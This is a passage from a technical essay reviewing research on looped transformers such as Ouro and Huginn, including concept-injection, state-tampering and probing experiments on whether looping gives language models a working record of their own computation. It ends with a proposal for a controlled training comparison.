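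Dadfar (February 2026) looks for a more specific connection between words such as "loop" in a model's self-descriptions and the model's activations. If a model wrote "loop" mainly when its activations were repeating, the word would carry some information about its state, even if the rest of the description were inaccurate.

But the causation behind such a correlation could run in either direction. Repeating activations might make the model write "loop", or writing about loops might produce repetitive text, which would then make the activations repeat. In the second case, the word would have helped cause the state it matches. If the correlation reflects self-description, it should be weaker or absent when the model writes "loop" about something else, such as a roller coaster.

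Even if "loop" correlated with repeating activations only in self-descriptions, the correlation wouldn't show which caused the other. An experimenter could settle this by fixing the text before "loop" might appear, changing only how much the activations repeated, and measuring the probability of the word. If the probability rose with the repetition, the description would depend on the internal state through something other than the text already written. The experimenter would also have to check that the same change didn't raise the probability of "loop" in unrelated text, such as a sentence about roller coasters.

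## Networks that loop their hidden state

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within a single pass. A standard transformer has no such loops, though it may write about loops in its own processing. Rereading text returns only a token to the bottom layer, while looping returns thousands of numbers, which could include traces of uncertainty and of answers the network nearly produced. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, therefore hoped that looping would act as a form of introspection, with each loop monitoring what the previous one computed.

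In the 17 × 6 example, the first loop might end with "112" slightly ahead of "102", and the second could start from that state and put "102" ahead before the model wrote anything. A report based on such a process would meet Lindsey's internality criterion, because it wouldn't depend on anything the model had written. But looping brings a network closer to a self-model only if the state carries information about the network, such as how reliable its current guess is, and later loops use that information. Newton's method also passes its working state from one step to the next, and it has no representation of itself.

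Looping doesn't help with authorship. All the loops for one token finish before the sampler draws it, and the next position starts again from that token and the cache. The same text still leads to the same state, whoever wrote it. (One model below starts from random numbers, but these carry no information about the writer.)

### Carrying the question or rereading it

In the basic looped transformer, the question x enters only once, as the first hidden state h₀ = P(x), and each loop then computes hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ). Other designs re-inject the question, so that every loop receives it afresh:

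e = P(x), then hᵣ₊₁ = F(e, hᵣ)

Newton's formula for the square root of 2, ½(x + 2/x), is of the second kind. The estimate x changes, but the formula supplies the 2 at every step. If someone changed the estimate from 1.5 to 5 halfway through, the method would still converge to 1.4142. If the method instead had to carry the 2 along with the estimate, as a pair (x, a) with a = 2, and someone changed a to 3, it would converge to 1.7321, the square root of 3 instead of 2.

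Looped language models behave similarly. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. In five models that carry the question in their hidden state, noise four times the size of the state produced broken text or fluent answers to different questions. At twice the size, the models still wrote fluently but often misread the request. Even noise fifty times the size of the state had little effect on three models that re-inject the question, as expected, because their training starts them from random states.

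In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a looped language model named after the snake that eats its own tail. Versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. The larger version runs all 48 of its layers four times. Training scores a next-word prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop has to leave a state that the output layer can decode.

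*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that feeds the question back into its repeated layers on each round. Two layers process the input, four repeat, and two produce the output. The repeated block starts from random numbers and runs a random number of times during training, 32 on average. Training scores only the final output, and gradients flow back through at most the last eight rounds.

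The Tiny Recursive Model solves puzzles such as Sudoku. It keeps a current answer y separate from a hidden state z and uses one two-layer network to update both:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated several times, then y ← f(y, z)

*Less is More* (2025) explains the division in terms of memory. Without z, the network would have no record of how it had reached its answer, and without y, it would have to store the answer in z, leaving less room for reasoning. Splitting the hidden state further lowered accuracy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a fall from 87.4% to 77.6% for a version with more hidden states.

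Of the three designs, this one looks most like a person revising a draft with notes beside it. But y may represent only "a candidate solution to this puzzle", with no reference to the network. Similarly, AlphaFold's input for its previous draft could hold a structure from another program. The hidden state z is a better place to look for a self-model, since a record of how the network reached its answer would be information about the network. High accuracy on Sudoku doesn't show that z contains such a record, because z could hold partial results about the puzzle instead.

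### Settling into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for up to 128 loops on school maths problems. In three of them, including Huginn, the state at each layer soon stopped changing from one loop to the next. The state still differed between layers, so each later loop repeated the same sequence of states. The fourth model, the smaller Ouro, never settled into a repeating sequence.

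Each loop also went through much the same stages as a whole ordinary transformer. In Ouro, for example, the later layers of a loop moved the state towards a prediction of the next word, and the early layers of the next loop moved it away again. Huginn's attention pattern didn't resemble any ordinary model's. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to how Huginn rescales its state at every layer.

To explain why some loops settle, Blayney and colleagues use a simplified update. With a single number ρ in place of the matrix that carries the state forward, and leaving out the nonlinear part, it is

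hᵣ₊₁ = ρ hᵣ + B e

where B e is the contribution of the re-injected question. A disturbance to the state shrinks by a factor of ρ per loop. If ρ is 0.25, only about 6% of it is left after two loops, but if ρ is 1, it never fades. When they trained small models with different values of ρ, the model with 0.25 remained stable far beyond the 16 loops it had met in training. The one with 1.0 didn't, and its predictions got worse.

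Settling limits what a network can represent about its own past computation. If the network reaches the same final state from any starting point, that state depends only on the question, so it can't record that the leading answer was first "112" and later changed. The settled state could still represent how reliable the present answer is, but not how the network reached it.

Whether Ouro settles depends on its size and on the test. Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test, counting a token as settled if the last changes to its state were less than a quarter as large as the first. Over six loops, 93–96% of tokens settled in the larger Ouro and 10–19% in the smaller.

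They also found that in six of the eight models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens already had their final top choice after the first loop. The models didn't change their choice noticeably more often on harder maths problems. Extra loops could also do harm, much as rechecking can. In the smaller of two Ouro models tuned for reasoning, later loops replaced a right first guess about the next word of a prompt with a wrong one more often than the reverse (9.1% against 7.0%).

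### Looking for a hidden chain of thought

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that a looped model can simulate written reasoning by working through one step per loop, with each step held in its hidden state instead of written down. Le and colleagues point out that, besides loops, the model constructed in the proof needs extra token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads.

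The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's hidden states during arithmetic and found little sign of ordered steps, but did not rule them out. Huginn also did far better when it could write out its working.

The clearest positive result comes from a small artificial task. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models a shuffled list of links between 16 points on a circle and asked which point lay a certain number of links from the start. They trained a four-layer block, run eight times, on the text of these problems, without scoring the intermediate points. Using probes, they still found those points appearing one after another as the loops went on. They confirmed that the model used these points by patching in states from a run with a different starting point.

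An ordinary 32-layer model trained in the same way never solved the task. At a lower learning rate it solved it in four runs out of five, but on a four-link problem nothing beyond the starting point could be decoded until layer 26, and then all the points appeared within five layers. When Sesodia and colleagues also scored predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, the ordinary model also formed a staircase, though an uneven one. So looping favours step-by-step work, but training the intermediate layers to make predictions can produce something similar without looping.

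A hidden chain of thought is not necessarily a self-model. Here, its steps are points on a circle and contain no information about the network.

### Why the same weights do different work

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026), looped models trained on a similar task moved one link along the path in some loops and two in others, then stayed at the answer once they reached it. The weights were identical in every loop, so the difference had to come from the hidden state.

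Wu and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear adjustment to the state while keeping the weights fixed. After the model had finished a problem, one adjustment made an extra loop move one link further 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% without it. Another made the same loop move two links 98.2% of the time. Swapping the attention patterns between the two runs could switch the result, so the state was apparently controlling where the network's attention went.

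The hidden state therefore serves as both data and instructions, like the text inside a quine. It may also have to distinguish "finished" from "not finished", in which case the network would be using information about its own progress. This is a self-model in the same weak sense as the error term in Newton's method, because progress along a path can be determined from the path itself. Wu and colleagues could alter the state from outside, and the network continued from the altered state.

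Even the repetition may not require a loop. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared looped models with models that start shallow and grow by duplicating their middle layers, after which the copies' weights can diverge. Both kinds relied more on their late layers than an ordinary model did, and both showed a pattern that repeated every four layers.

### Signs that an answer will be right

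The hidden state of a looped model can contain information about whether the model will succeed. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a version of Ouro, using the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions and excluding cases where it had already stated an answer. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, the probe ranked the successful one higher 75.8% of the time. Ranking them by the model's confidence in the tokens it had written was correct 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

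The difficulty of the questions explains some of this, but not all. When the probe compared two attempts at the same question, it still ranked them correctly in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a separate language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well on a second set of questions, so much of the information was also in the text. Probes can also rank finished answers in an ordinary transformer, so this kind of information isn't unique to looped networks.

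Kirin found no evidence that Ouro uses the signal. Steering along it didn't improve the answers, and neither did giving extra loops to questions that the probe marked as hard.

Chen and colleagues tested whether more loops would help Ouro put such information into words. They had it judge whether answers to maths problems were correct, and compared its judgements with a probe's. With more loops, Ouro's judgements generally improved and the probe's slowly got worse, so the gap closed partly because the states had become less informative. They call this self-verification, but a different model wrote the answers, so the experiment tests how well Ouro checks another model's answers.

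They also repeated Lindsey's injected-thought experiment on Ouro with 50 concepts, injecting each one in a single loop. Ouro detected injections mainly when they came close to the final loop, and it got better at naming the concept only when the injection was in the final loop. If every loop monitored the one before, early injections should instead have been the easiest to report, since they left the most loops in which to detect them.

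### Ouro rebuilds and Huginn recomputes

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) propose an explanation for why early changes disappear. They applied the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, to the larger Ouro, to Huginn with 16 rounds, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model.

Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens found words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, third and fourth loops, it found "Italy", which wasn't in the prompt. But when they used the lens's average slopes to carry the second loop's "Italy" pattern into the third, hardly any of it arrived. The third loop seemed to produce "Italy" again in its own way.

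Between loops, Ouro's hidden state is close to a prediction of the next word. Decoding it directly after the third loop gives the model's final choice for 92% of tokens. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop decodes its result into this form and the next loop encodes it again. The state is therefore a little like the blend of likely words that self-conditioning returns to a diffusion model, but it must contain more than that because Ouro has no other copy of the question.

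To test this, they replaced one concept with another in the middle of a problem and checked whether the answer changed to fit.

| Loops in which they held the new concept in place | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

When a change in the second loop failed, the new answer had typically risen to seventh place by the end of that loop, then dropped to 44th while the old answer returned to the top. A change in the fourth loop failed because the old answer was already firmly established and no loops remained in which to move it.

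The network could have recovered by working out the answer again from whatever else was in the state, without any record that something had changed, so the recovery doesn't show that it detected and corrected the tampering. The later loops could rebuild a missing piece only if enough of the rest had survived. Removing one concept's direction in the second loop left all 42 answers intact, but removing the ten directions that best described the state left only six.

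The lens could read an intermediate answer in Huginn by the second or third round and in every later round, which at first suggested that Huginn retained information better. Wang and Reid then swapped the re-injected question partway through for one that differed by a single word. The final output changed to the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few of the 16 rounds received the new question. The old answer faded within about two rounds, and the new one was near the top within about four.

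So Huginn works out its result again from the question in every round instead of carrying it forward. Removing the question altogether also destroyed the answer, but this is weaker evidence than the swap, which gave Huginn an ordinary input. Huginn had never run without a question in training and might have failed for that reason alone.

Both networks are poor at carrying information about their earlier state from one loop to the next, which is what seemed promising about loops. Huginn has direct access to its previous state but soon overwrites it with information from the question. Ouro depends on its previous state but rebuilds the content in each loop.

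### Naming an injected concept

Wang and Reid also tested whether the models could report their internal states. In one test, they replaced a concept that the model was about to name. In the other, they injected a concept unrelated to what the model was doing, then asked it what it was thinking about.

| | Ouro | Huginn | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48, run four times | 2, then 4 run sixteen times, then 2 | 64, run once |
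| Where training scores predictions | After every loop | Final output | Final output |
| Replaced concept among the top five answers | 80% | 98% | 69% |
| Injected concept as the top answer | 31% | Never (0 of 97) | Never |

Huginn did best of the three models when the experimenters replaced a concept it was already going to report with a different one, but it never reported a concept injected with no concept there to replace. For example, as the injection of "lightning" got stronger, the word rose from 7,524th to 8th among Ouro's possible answers and from 10,533rd to 189th among Qwen's. In Huginn it rose from 15,969th to 3,755th with the weakest injection and hardly moved with stronger ones.

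Huginn loops more than Ouro and reported nothing, so recurrence alone didn't enable these models to report a new internal state. Success was associated with training every loop to be decodable. Wang and Reid claim in a heading that reporting new content *requires* such training, which is too strong. Macar and colleagues got Gemma3-27B, an unlooped model of the same size as Qwen3.6-27B, to name injected concepts, though they used a different kind of vector and began the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected something.

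Ouro's 31% is also weaker evidence of self-modelling than it sounds. Wang and Reid built each vector from the lens, so it pointed towards saying a particular word. Ouro's training makes the path from state to words unusually direct, so the vector could have produced the word without Ouro representing the state as its own. This is the problem of causal bypassing again, and it is more serious here because Wang and Reid asked Ouro only for the name, not whether it noticed an injection.

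The lens also misses anything the model is holding but not using, because it measures how much a state affects the model's output. When Wang and Reid gave the models lists of words to keep in mind, the lens found fewer than three words at a time in any model, and another way of using the same lens roughly doubled the count. A record such as "I changed my answer" might not affect the output until someone asked about it. Huginn's old answer lost its influence after the swap, but the lens can't show that no trace of it remained.

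### A training comparison that could settle it

Ouro and Huginn differ in several ways besides where training scores their predictions. Ouro was trained on nearly ten times as much text as Huginn, receives the question only at the start instead of at every loop, repeats its whole stack of layers and always ran four loops in training. Qwen has about ten times as many weights as Ouro. With only one trained model per design, any of these differences could explain the 31%. A version of Ouro with further training in reasoning also scored 31%, but it isn't an independent case because its training started from the first version's weights.

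Someone would have to train six networks that differed only in the features under test:

| Network | Same weights in every loop | Question re-injected | Predictions scored | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | After every loop | Ouro |
| B | Yes | No | At the end only | Sesodia and colleagues' small looped model |
| C | Yes | Yes | After every loop | None in these studies |
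| D | Yes | Yes | At the end only | Huginn |
| E | No | No | At matching depths | Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary model with extra scoring |
| F | No | No | At the end only | Qwen3.6-27B |

All six networks should run the same number of layers per token, see the same text in the same order and be trained as assistants in the same way. Each needs several training runs and a learning rate tuned for it, because Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary model went from never solving the task to nearly always solving it when only the learning rate changed. Networks E and F would have more weights than the others, so the comparison also needs smaller unlooped networks with as many weights as the looped ones. Kapl and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, one matching the number of layers run per token and the other matching the number of weights.

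Loops can be scored to varying degrees. Le and colleagues describe a two-loop model in which raising the weight on the first loop's predictions from 0.01 to 0.05 improved accuracy after that loop from 42.1% to 46.0%, without reducing accuracy after the second. If reports of injected concepts depend on decodability, they should become more common as this weight increases.

The networks would probably have to be about as large as Ouro, since very small ones might fail only because they couldn't process the question. Converting an existing model would take less compute than training one from scratch. LoopUS, one of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, began as an ordinary Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights.

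The tests should inject vectors taken from ordinary activations, not from the lens, and ask the network whether it notices anything and what the concept is. They should include trials with no injection, and trials that ask about another character in the conversation.

If recurrence were enough, B and D would report injections better than F. If decodable states were enough, A, C and E would do better than B, D and F, and E would gain about as much as the looped networks. If only A and C improved, the ability would depend on having both recurrence and decodable states. If a network got better at naming concepts but not at telling its own injections from another character's, the training would have made it better at putting its states into words without improving its model of itself.
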